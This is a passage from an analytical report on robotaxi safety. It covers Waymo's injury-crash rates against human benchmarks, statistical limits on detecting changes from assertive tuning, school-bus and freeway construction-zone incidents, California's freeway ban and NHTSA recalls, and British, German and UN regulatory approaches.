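NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent to Tesla that December, describes an investigation into whether the software accurately detects signals, signs and lane markings (perception) and responds to them appropriately (planning). A car that mistakes a red light for a green one needs better perception, and choosing the Sloth setting won't fix that. The investigation opened as a preliminary evaluation, a stage at which NHTSA gathers evidence and has not concluded that there is a defect.

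Tesla's profiles could provide better evidence about tuning than Waymo's fleet does, because identical cars use different settings on the same roads. Tesla could publish violations per mile for each profile, but comparing those rates directly would be misleading, since people who pick the Mad Max profile may also be slower to intervene when the car speeds. Comparing the same owner's trips under different profiles would remove part of that bias, and assigning profiles at random would remove more.

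In Tesla's driverless robotaxis, however, the company is responsible for the choice. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that these cars speed in school zones (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and NHTSA lists no crashes. The allegation covers an estimated 1,000 cars, and the agency has yet to grant or deny the petition.

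### What a fair comparison with human drivers would need

Human drivers break these rules too. Austin's school district has reported thousands of illegal passes of its buses in one school year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer said he was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass buses illegally before it decided on the recall, but the recall report gives no figures for this.

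Thousands of violations by people and a few dozen by Waymos don't show who drives better, because there are far more human drivers. What matters is how often each of them passes a bus when they should stop. Suppose human drivers in Austin meet a stopped school bus a million times in a year and pass it illegally 5,000 times, a rate of 0.5 per cent. Here is how Waymo's 19 documented incidents would compare, depending on how many stopped buses its cars had met:

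| Stopped buses met by Waymos | Waymo's violation rate | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.95% | Nearly twice as high |
| 3,800 | 0.5% | The same |
| 10,000 | 0.19% | Less than half |

The same 19 incidents could therefore make Waymo look much worse or much better than human drivers. NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each of its cars had met, and the answer would supply the missing number for Waymo. For human drivers, cameras on school buses could count the vehicles that stop as well as those that don't. The bus in the January incident already had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arm, and they work the same way whether a person or software is driving.

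Both counts would have to come from the same roads and times of day, because a bus is easier to miss on a wide road with several lanes. They would also have to be large enough to distinguish a real difference from luck. If human drivers break the rule in 0.5 per cent of encounters, they would be expected to commit five violations in 1,000 encounters, so two or three by Waymos could be luck. In 10,000 encounters, the expected number would be 50, and a count of 25 for Waymos would be unlikely to be due to chance.

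A lack of reports from a city is not good evidence that its robotaxis follow traffic rules, because a school district that doesn't look for violations will document few of them. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week (2026) that it had documented no traffic violations around its buses, but other districts didn't respond.

Other violations need different denominators. For parking, researchers should divide tickets by passenger stops and compare Waymos with taxis and Uber cars, since a private car may park only a few times a day. For red lights and stop signs, they should divide violations by the number of times a car reached one and had to stop. Roadside cameras could record violations by Waymos and human drivers in the same way, whereas citations depend on where police are watching and whether the law lets them cite a car with no driver.

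Waymo would also have to break its figures down by software release. A single total for 2025 would combine results from cautious and assertive driving, and from before and after Waymo replaced the software that mishandled school buses.

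## What the injury record shows, and whether assertive driving changed it

It is reasonable to measure injuries per mile driven, because a crash can happen anywhere on a trip. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage and has to report its crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can calculate an injury rate for its fleet. Other robotaxi companies publish little or no mileage.

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The cars' rate did not visibly rise in the months when people began to describe them as pushy, but a rise of 10 or 20 per cent could easily be too small to show up in the figures.

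### Building a human benchmark

A human benchmark is the estimated crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. Waymo calculates its benchmark from state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of how far people drive.

The rate counts vehicles in crashes, not crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. A robotaxi fleet is like one of those drivers, so comparing it with crashes per mile would, in this example, make it look twice as bad as it is. In 2022, US police reports covered 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

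Companies also have to report much milder crashes than human drivers do. Until June 2025, NHTSA required them to report any crash that damaged property. It then set a threshold of $1,000, but kept the old rule for crashes in which the self-driving car hit something or no other vehicle was involved. No records of human drivers' crashes follow these rules, so Waymo has stopped comparing minor crashes. It compares crashes that injure anyone, set off an airbag, or cause a serious injury or death, all of which companies had to report before and after the change.

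NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo corrects for this, which raises the human injury rate by nearly half. It does not correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

The benchmark covers passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads in the counties where Waymo operates. It gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. The weighting matters because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the San Francisco benchmark and 1.95 in the Phoenix one. The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

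Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and injuries to anyone involved. Its total therefore includes crashes in which a driver runs into a Waymo that has braked for no reason or stopped in the road. But it leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo, such as when a driver swerves around a stalled Waymo and hits a cyclist. Police records omit the equivalent crashes for human-driven cars too, but a fleet that often stops in traffic may cause more of them.

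### Waymo's figures through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Here is how its crashes compare with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. The first three rows follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes:

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
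| **Any injury** | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| **Serious injury or death** | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| **An airbag in any vehicle** | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| **An injury, with a pedestrian involved** | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| **An injury, with a cyclist involved** | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| **An injury, with a motorcyclist involved** | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain these differences. The data are consistent with a reduction of about 79 to 85 per cent in all injury crashes. The range for serious injuries is wider, about 85 to 99 per cent, because the estimate is based on three crashes. Waymo doesn't compare deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles for a meaningful result.

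The biggest reduction is at intersections, where Waymo had 15 vehicle-to-vehicle injury crashes, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. The reduction is smallest for front-to-rear crashes, at 48 per cent, and these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

Waymo's injury rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The rate for human drivers varies much more between cities, so Waymo's rate is 90 per cent lower than theirs in San Francisco but only 65 per cent lower in Los Angeles. The overall reduction of 82 per cent therefore depends partly on where Waymo does most of its driving.

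### Outside checks

The most independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, dealt with the mismatch in reporting by reading the crash reports. They started with 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024, involving several companies, and removed those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each of the remaining 736 to the police, and answered yes or maybe for 22 per cent.

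That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68 per cent reduction. For injury crashes, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an 81 per cent reduction, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

The 68 per cent figure depends on the researchers' judgement of which Waymo crashes were worth reporting. If they had included twice as many, the reduction would have been 37 per cent. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin. However, Collision Repair Mag notes that Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles in Austin, in which a human driver would have had perhaps two crashes.

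The San Francisco result measures something different from Waymo's 90 per cent, though it looks weak by comparison. Teoh and colleagues included crashes that only damaged property, which Californian police records often miss, so their crash rate for human drivers was probably too low. They also compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urbanised area, including places with easier roads than the dense streets where Waymo did much of its driving.

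Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, worked with Waymo to study insurance claims instead. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results for 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury than human drivers overall. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. These were liability claims by third parties, so they give more weight to crashes that were Waymo's fault, which a more assertive setting would probably affect most.

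Waymo's researchers also published a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025. InsideEVs reports that more than half of those miles were in Phoenix and only about 800,000 in Austin. Waymo reports reductions of 92 per cent in crashes that injured pedestrians and 82 per cent each in those that injured cyclists and motorcyclists. Peer reviewers checked the method, but the researchers were assessing their own employer.

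All three studies support the claim that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile. None can show how assertive driving affected injuries, because their data end before Bindley reported on the new style in 2025. All three also rely on mileage data supplied by Waymo.

### How far the estimate could fall

Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, so a crash that would have hurt a human driver may hurt no one. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured this effect in federal crash reports from several companies. Among the more severe driverless crashes, 28 per cent injured someone, compared with 66 per cent of similar human crashes. When the self-driving car had passengers, the share was 44 per cent. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap between driverless and human crashes.

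Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer, although the airbag crash rate for human drivers is not corrected for unreported crashes.

Jang's figures also allow a rough stress test. If Waymo's empty cars had injured people as often as the occupied ones, its 183 injury crashes would rise to about 285, still 72 per cent below the benchmark. If we also assume that all injury crashes involving human drivers were reported, the reduction would shrink to 59 per cent. Both assumptions are deliberately harsh, because some human crashes certainly go unreported and cars with passengers may drive on busier roads than empty ones.

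Some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete, as Hawkins (2026) reported for The Verge. Quartz (2026) mentions analysts' concerns that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance and that catastrophic crashes are rare. Waymo responds to the concern about roads by saying that its benchmark comes from the same areas. That makes the comparison fair for those streets, but it provides no evidence about country roads or snow. Waymo agrees that it needs more miles to assess deaths.

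Another objection is that the benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh told Claims Journal that Waymo's cars do better partly because they don't get drunk or distracted. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

This objection matters for tuning because Waymo's injury rate could rise fivefold and still be lower than the human one. A company could therefore choose a noticeably more dangerous setting and still truthfully advertise that its cars are safer than human drivers. To find out whether a setting is too assertive, researchers have to compare it with another setting on the same car.

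### Injury rates as the cars became more assertive

No public figures compare Waymo's settings directly, but its quarterly releases allow a rough test:

| Release | Total miles | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer serious-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to September 2025 | 127 million | 81% | 90% |
| Waymo, to December 2025 | 171 million | 82% | 92% |
| Waymo, to March 2026 | 221 million | 82% | 94% |
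| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271 million | 82% | 95% |

These totals go back to the start of the service, so they hide recent changes. If injury crashes had been 50 per cent more frequent from April to June 2026, the overall reduction would have slipped only from 82 to 81 per cent. Subtracting each release from the next gives a clearer picture:

| Period | Miles added | Injury crashes | Crashes per million miles | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
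|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Up to September 2025** | 127.2 million | 94 | 0.74 | 505 | 81% |
| **October to December 2025** | 43.6 million | 28 | 0.64 | 161 | 83% |
| **January to March 2026** | 49.9 million | 34 | 0.68 | 197 | 83% |
| **April to June 2026** | 50.7 million | 27 | 0.53 | 161 | 83% |

Waymo's injury rate was 0.74 per million miles up to September 2025 and 0.62 in the nine months after. Part of this fall probably reflects easier roads, because the human rate for the places where Waymo drove also fell. Compared with human drivers, Waymo did slightly better in the later period, but there were so few crashes that the figures are consistent with anything from a 31 per cent improvement to a 23 per cent deterioration.

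The types of crash also give no sign that pushing in caused harm. Such harm would probably show up in crashes at intersections, between vehicles side by side, and with pedestrians. Waymo had 20 injury crashes of these types up to September 2025 and 14 since then, over a longer distance. The only type that grew faster than the mileage was secondary crashes, in which a car is caught in a collision that has already begun. These rose from 8 to 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

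The improvement in Waymo's serious-injury rate is less certain than it looks. Waymo had counted three serious-injury crashes by September 2025, after 127 million miles, and still only three by June 2026, while the number expected from human drivers rose from 30 to 58. That is good news, but even if the true rate had never changed, there was about a one in ten chance that all three crashes would fall in those first 127 million miles. The count could also rise later, because Waymo leaves a case out until it has the police report. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025) reported that an earlier release, covering nearly 100 million miles, showed a 91 per cent reduction. The dip to 90 per cent in the next release probably came from a single additional crash.

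Even a clear change in these rates would be hard to attribute to driving style:

- **The date is unknown.** If Waymo made its cars more assertive in early 2025, much of the first period already includes the new style.
- **The places changed.** Waymo joined up its service areas around San Francisco and began serving more airports, as Waymo notes. The January to March figures also include all of its earlier driving in Atlanta, which previous releases left out.
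- **The software improved.** Better perception or prediction could have prevented enough crashes to hide an increase caused by assertive driving.

Separate figures for each software release would help, but Waymo pools them because smaller groups give less certain results.

### How many miles it takes to notice a change

Suppose Waymo did publish the date of the change and nothing else about its service had altered. The distance needed to detect a rise in injuries would be roughly

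M = 7.84 × (2 + r) / (r² × λ)

where M is the number of miles, in millions, that the fleet has to drive both before and after the change, r is the size of the rise (0.1 for 10 per cent) and λ is the original number of injury crashes per million miles. The factor 7.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. With 183 crashes in 271.3 million miles, λ is 0.675. Waymo drives about 4 million miles a week, so the results are as follows:

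| Rise in injury crashes | Miles needed before, and again after | Driving time for each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 billion | 12 years |
| 20% | 640 million | 3 years |
| 50% | 116 million | 7 months |
| 100% | 35 million | 2 months |

Waymo has driven more than 116 million miles both before and after September 2025. If injury crashes had risen by half at about that time, the figures would probably show it. They can't rule out a rise of 10 per cent. To detect one, each period would need about nine times the miles Waymo has driven in total so far. A larger fleet would cover that distance sooner but would also drive in more new places, making the comparison harder.

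Serious injuries are even rarer, with three in 271 million miles. At that rate, detecting even a doubling would take about 2.1 billion miles on each side of the comparison.

At Waymo's present mileage, a 10 per cent rise in injury crashes would mean about one more a month across five cities. Nobody could tell which crash was the additional one, and each would have its own explanation, such as a driver who ran a red light or a cyclist hidden by a van.

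Obstruction is much easier to notice. On the day of the San Francisco blackout alone, Waymo's cars made nearly nine times as many long stops as there are injury crashes in its whole record. Anyone stuck behind a stalled car can see what is causing the delay, and some will film it or call the city. Changes in frequent events also take less driving to detect. If a fleet obstructed traffic a hypothetical 100 times per million miles, about four weeks of driving before a change and four weeks after would be enough to detect a 10 per cent difference.

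A company that makes its cars more assertive can see the benefit within weeks, while a modest increase in injuries might take years to detect. Near misses happen more often than injuries, so they would give an earlier warning, as long as researchers know how often each kind leads to a crash.

### The child struck in Santa Monica

In January 2026, a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, and the NTSB opened an investigation, as Teoh and colleagues mention. Waymo's count of injury crashes with pedestrians rose from five to six between the end of December and the end of March, so the Santa Monica crash was probably the only one in those three months.

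Smart Cities Dive reports that Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, wants people to judge the technology by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video, isolated incident". That is the right way to judge whether Waymos are safer than human drivers, but a good average doesn't show that a particular car was travelling at a sensible speed on a particular street. The school-bus violations came from a specific fault that Waymo's injury rate would not have revealed.

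Little is known about how Waymo chooses speeds near schools. The company says it designs its cars to follow the speed limit, and Teoh told Claims Journal that "to our knowledge, they don't speed". But the limit is only a maximum, and the cars' tuning determines how far below it they slow when children are nearby or parked vehicles hide the pavement. Waymo's crash tables don't include speeds.

A small difference in speed can determine whether a car hits a pedestrian. Suppose a child steps out 10 metres ahead of a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². The car hits the child at about 16 mph if it was travelling at 25 mph, but stops half a metre short if it was travelling at 20 mph. Driving through a 200-metre school zone at 20 mph instead of 25 adds less than five seconds to the trip.

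## What regulators require and what they punish

Regulators could narrow a company's choices, such as how fast its cars drive near schools, by saying how a planner should rank limiting injuries, obeying traffic rules and keeping traffic moving. Most put limiting injuries first. They are much less clear about whether a car may break a rule to avoid holding up traffic, such as when it is stuck behind a stopped delivery truck.

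| | If a rule conflicts with safety | If a rule conflicts with traffic flow |
|---|---|---|
| **California** | The car may break the rule | No general exception |
| **US federal law** | Only the safety risk matters | Left to the states |
| **Britain** | Cars must be both safe and legal, within tolerances | Depends on principles the government has to write |
| **Germany** | Human life comes first | The car stops and a person decides |
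| **UN Regulation No. 157** | Cars must avoid preventable collisions and obey local rules | Left to each country |
| **China** | No explicit ranking in the main rules | Mostly left to cities |

### California's rules of April 2026

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits that companies need to run driverless cars in the state. Under its 2018 rules, a company had to certify that it had designed its cars to obey traffic law, except when breaking it would make passengers or other road users safer. The exception would cover crossing a double yellow line to avoid a cyclist, but probably not crossing it to get past a delivery truck, because that mainly saves time.

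The California DMV overhauled its rules on 28 April 2026. According to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. That is too few miles to measure how often the cars injure people, because an average human driver would have one injury crash in about 150,000 miles at the rate in the San Francisco benchmark. The DMV therefore also asks for a safety case, a structured argument that the car and its operation are safe.

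The same rules opened the state to heavy driverless trucks, which need 500,000 miles at each stage. Teamsters California, a trade union body, is suing to have the truck rules repealed because it considers the DMV's process flawed (Teamsters, 2026).

The police officers who saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn in San Bruno in 2025 could only complain to a remote operator. Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes how it works:

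1. The officer leaves the notice in the car with its registration papers, hands it to someone from the company at the scene, or sends it to the company.
2. The company has 72 hours to pass the notice on to the DMV. If the officer thought the driving could have injured somebody, they can mark the notice for priority review, and the company then has only 24 hours.
3. If the company misses the deadline, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

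A notice carries no fine, as Wheelfront points out, so a robotaxi company pays nothing for running a red light. It does pay for parking violations such as blocking a bike lane, and Waymo's parking tickets in San Francisco averaged $115 each.

The company's permit is worth far more than any fine, so notices could still be an effective deterrent. They resemble penalty points on a driving licence, except that one licence covers the whole fleet. But drivers know how many points they can get before they lose their licence, while the DMV's memo doesn't specify how many notices will lead the department to act. News coverage of the freeway ban also doesn't include the number of notices police have issued so far.

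The April rules also deal with cars that get in the way. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. During the San Francisco blackout, one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Local emergency officials can issue a geofencing order, which temporarily closes an area to driverless cars. Companies then have two minutes to direct any cars inside to leave, and no other driverless cars may enter.

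Geofencing orders limit how cautious a planner can be. A car that stops whenever it is unsure may stay inside the closed area, which could lead to restrictions on the company's permit. Leaving in a hurry is also risky, because firefighters and injured people may be on the road. The deadline seems to apply to when the company instructs its cars, not to when the last car gets out, so the cars would have some time to leave carefully.

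Companies must also report hard braking, immobilised vehicles and their fleets' mileage. The first two are typical faults of an overcautious planner, and the Public Utilities Commission's stoppage metric doesn't include hard braking. With the mileage, the DMV can calculate rates and check whether a company is reducing its stops by braking later and harder.

### How Waymo lost access to California's freeways

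Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The first known construction-zone incidents happened in Phoenix. On 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymos drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned freeway construction zones six times in all, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

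On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into an active construction zone. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, told reporters that it "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge" (The Washington Times, 2026).

Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The second error can arise from caution. For example, a car that defensively moves away from a merging lorry may end up among road workers.

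Waymo took its cars off freeways on 19 May and later recalled 3,871 of them. The new software recognised construction zones better, ranked them above other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo began installing it on 16 June, began returning to freeways on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incursions into closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. Waymo had updated the software again on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

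The DMV's own account describes three Waymos entering a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates this to 5 November, but it may be the same event that Waymo's recall report puts on 9 November. The later date would mean that the cars entered the closure despite the new software update, which they would not yet have had on the 5th.

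On 6 November, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to get past highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break, which means holding back all lanes while a crew works ahead. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, points out that this is dangerous because a car that gets through enters a stretch of road that workers or police believe is closed. Rivers reports that the Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder. According to Potter, the officers had no contact with the company and improvised the manoeuvre that blocked the car.

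On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to both the commercial and driverless-testing permits. The DMV had determined that driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson says that the traffic break also contributed to the order, and that the incidents occurred after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incursions.

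The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. According to Potter, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has set no timetable.

After the order became public on 17 November, Waymo paused freeway rides in every market that had them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these markets as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo kept its city-street service running and planned to continue freeway tests with a specialist in the car, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

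Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire fleet. One dealt with closed freeway lanes. Rivers reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy on 30 November and keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

The other recall concerned intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Drivers generally have to follow an officer's directions even when these contradict a sign or signal. The collision shows that the planner has to detect when an officer's instruction may be out of date, as well as follow it. Waymo finished the software update on 6 November.

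### Why the DMV acted when nobody was hurt

Waymo said the incident on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". None of the 11 incidents in the freeway recall led to a collision either. The DMV still imposed the ban, so it evidently didn't think it had to wait for an injury before acting.

Eleven incidents without a collision are weak evidence of safety. If each one had a 1 in 20 chance of ending in a crash, which would be an unacceptable risk for road workers, there would still be a 57 per cent chance of no crash in 11. A crash could also be severe, because a car at 65 mph has nearly seven times the energy of one at 25 mph, and construction workers have only cones to protect them.

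Waymo also pointed to its overall safety record, but its 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes comes from a comparison with human drivers on non-freeway roads. That makes it poor evidence about freeways and even poorer about construction zones. A fair comparison would require knowing how often human drivers enter coned-off lanes, which the DMV's published statement doesn't include. The DMV judged a specific fault that had recurred after attempts to fix it.

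A ban could also cause injuries elsewhere by moving trips onto city streets. If it moved 200,000 miles of driving a week, it would add about seven injury crashes a year at Waymo's street rate of 0.675 per million miles, minus any that the same trips would have caused on freeways. Preventing a car from hitting a group of workers at full speed could easily justify those added crashes. But whether the ban is justified depends on how likely such a crash was, which nobody has estimated publicly.

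The DMV restricted only Waymo's freeway driving, which limited the disruption to its service. In 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The April 2026 rules expressly allow narrower restrictions, including limits on location, speed, weather and fleet size. A regulator may act sooner if it can restrict one kind of driving without shutting down a whole fleet.

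The order puts pressure on Waymo to be more cautious near cones and flashing lights. The June software already slowed cars when they might be in a construction zone. But a car that mistakes stray cones on the hard shoulder for a closure may slow down sharply on an open freeway and risk being rear-ended, as Zoox cars did on city streets. Waymo therefore has to improve detection as well as caution, and the DMV would need figures on unnecessary braking to check that it had.

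### When a programmed violation becomes a safety defect

NHTSA enforces the federal vehicle safety law, which requires companies to fix any defect that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents. It can't write traffic tickets, because traffic law belongs to the states. But how the software drives is part of the vehicle's performance, so if the software breaks a traffic rule in a way that makes a crash more likely, NHTSA can treat that behaviour as a defect, just as it would a faulty brake.

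A recall does not require a crash. Tesla's rolling stops and Waymo's passing of school buses both led to recalls, although neither company knew of a resulting collision. Waymo told NHTSA in its school-bus report that the sensors that detect people remained fully functional while its cars drove past. This may have reduced the danger to children, but Waymo still accepted that passing the bus was riskier than staying stopped.

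The same law applies to caution. Zoox had to recall cars that braked unnecessarily hard, even though stopping too often doesn't break a rule in the way that running a red light does. Federal law therefore favours neither caution nor assertiveness. Delay alone is not a safety defect, so the law doesn't cover a robotaxi that makes a bus ten minutes late unless it also endangers somebody.

This leaves room for harmless rule-breaking. Waymo says openly that its cars cross double yellow lines to pass stopped trucks, and none of the recalls described here concerns that. But NHTSA publishes no list of acceptable violations, and a planner doesn't need federal approval before it goes on the road. So a company has to judge which violations are safe enough, and may find out only afterwards that NHTSA disagrees.

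Recalls also rely heavily on the company. In June, Waymo identified the cause, designed the remedy and chose to return to freeways 37 days after leaving them. Its cars were entering closed lanes again by October. Its school-bus remedy also failed to end the violations. A software recall costs a robotaxi company relatively little, because it can update its own cars without calling in any owners. But it loses rides every day it is barred from freeways, and the DMV's order requires it to prove that the fix works before it can return.

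### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain plans to settle more of these questions before the cars go into service. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a self-driving car only if it can drive itself both safely and legally. The Act defines "safely" as driving to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" as driving with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. It therefore allows some risk of breaking a rule, which resembles the tolerances that Wongpiromsarn added to rulebooks.

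The government must also write a statement of safety principles that aims for cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is stricter than Waymo's human benchmark, which covers all drivers, but harder to verify without a crash rate for careful and competent drivers alone. Regulators will probably have to rely more on comparing what the car does in simulated situations with what such a driver would do.

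Being a careful driver takes more than driving slowly. British law already defines careless driving in almost the same terms, as driving that falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver. Prosecutors' guidance also lists needlessly slow driving and braking without good cause as examples of driving without reasonable consideration for others. If the principles follow this approach, a car that keeps hesitating could fail the standard even if it never hits anything.

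The government called for evidence on the principles in June 2025 and has been aiming to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. The principles, or the detailed requirements that follow from them, will have to deal with questions that the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, asked the public in 2018.

In 2018, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked whether a self-driving car should be able to mount the pavement to avoid a collision, let an emergency vehicle pass or keep traffic moving. A human driver might reasonably do so in the first two cases if the pavement was empty. Doing it to keep traffic moving would put pedestrians at risk to save time for people in cars.

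**Speeding.** They asked whether a car might exceed the limit by as much as police currently tolerate. Under police guidance, enforcement generally starts at 10 per cent plus 2 mph over the limit, or 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. Matching the speed of traffic could avoid some conflicts with other drivers. But a car has 36 per cent more kinetic energy at 35 mph than at 30, and an entire fleet could end up routinely using a margin intended for occasional human lapses.

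**Edging through pedestrians.** They asked whether it could ever be acceptable for a car to move slowly through a group of people, putting anyone who refused to move at some risk of injury. If it is never acceptable, people who know this can hold up a car for as long as they like, but if it sometimes is, somebody has to approve programming the car to risk hurting a person who may be unable to move, such as someone who has fallen.

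Under the Act, the company behind an authorised car is responsible for how the car drives itself, and the person in the driving seat generally can't be prosecuted for it. If a car commits infractions, the government can fine the company, order it to correct the problem, or suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation. A British company could therefore be fined for the kind of moving violation that leads only to a notice in California.

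### Germany's ranking, and a person to override it

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving ranked these goals more explicitly in 2017, when it published 20 rules for self-driving cars. It considered such cars justifiable only if they promised to cause less harm than human drivers. Under the rules, a car in an unavoidable accident must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. It must not choose between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition.

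The commission's rules weren't binding, but a 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act turned several of them into law for driverless vehicles. These vehicles must have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority, and they must otherwise obey traffic law.

The amendment also requires a car that could continue only by breaking a traffic rule to go into a minimal risk condition and suggest possible manoeuvres to its technical supervisor, a person who oversees it from a distance. The supervisor then decides whether to approve one. A German robotaxi behind the stopped truck would therefore wait, propose crossing the solid line, and cross only if the supervisor agreed.

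This puts rules above traffic flow by default but lets a human make exceptions. The advantage is that a particular person is responsible for each deliberate violation. The drawback is the delay, which would grow if many cars needed approval at once, as Waymo's did in the San Francisco blackout. The wait could also conflict with Germany's general traffic rules, which forbid obstructing others more than is unavoidable in the circumstances. A company could reduce the delay by employing more supervisors, but it could not do as Waymo has and program its cars to cross the line on their own.

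### UN limits and Chinese staffing rules

UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that drive themselves on motorways while a human remains available to take over. These cars must obey the traffic rules of the country they are in and must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The European Union and Japan apply the regulation, but the United States and China are not parties to the underlying agreement.

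The original version of the regulation, for speeds up to 60 km/h, also sets a minimum gap to the car in front, which rises from 1 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), the minimum is 1.54 seconds, or about 23 metres. That is close to the cautious RSS distance of 25.7 metres and more than the 18 metres beyond which Ma and colleagues considered a follower overly conservative.

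If another driver cuts in, the car has to restore the gap at the next opportunity, but it may brake harshly only in an emergency. This makes a long following distance less of a nuisance to the drivers behind.

For cut-ins by a slower vehicle, the regulation also defines which collisions the car must be able to avoid. When the other vehicle enters the lane, the car must avoid hitting it if the time to collision, in seconds, is more than

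v/(2 × 6) + 0.35

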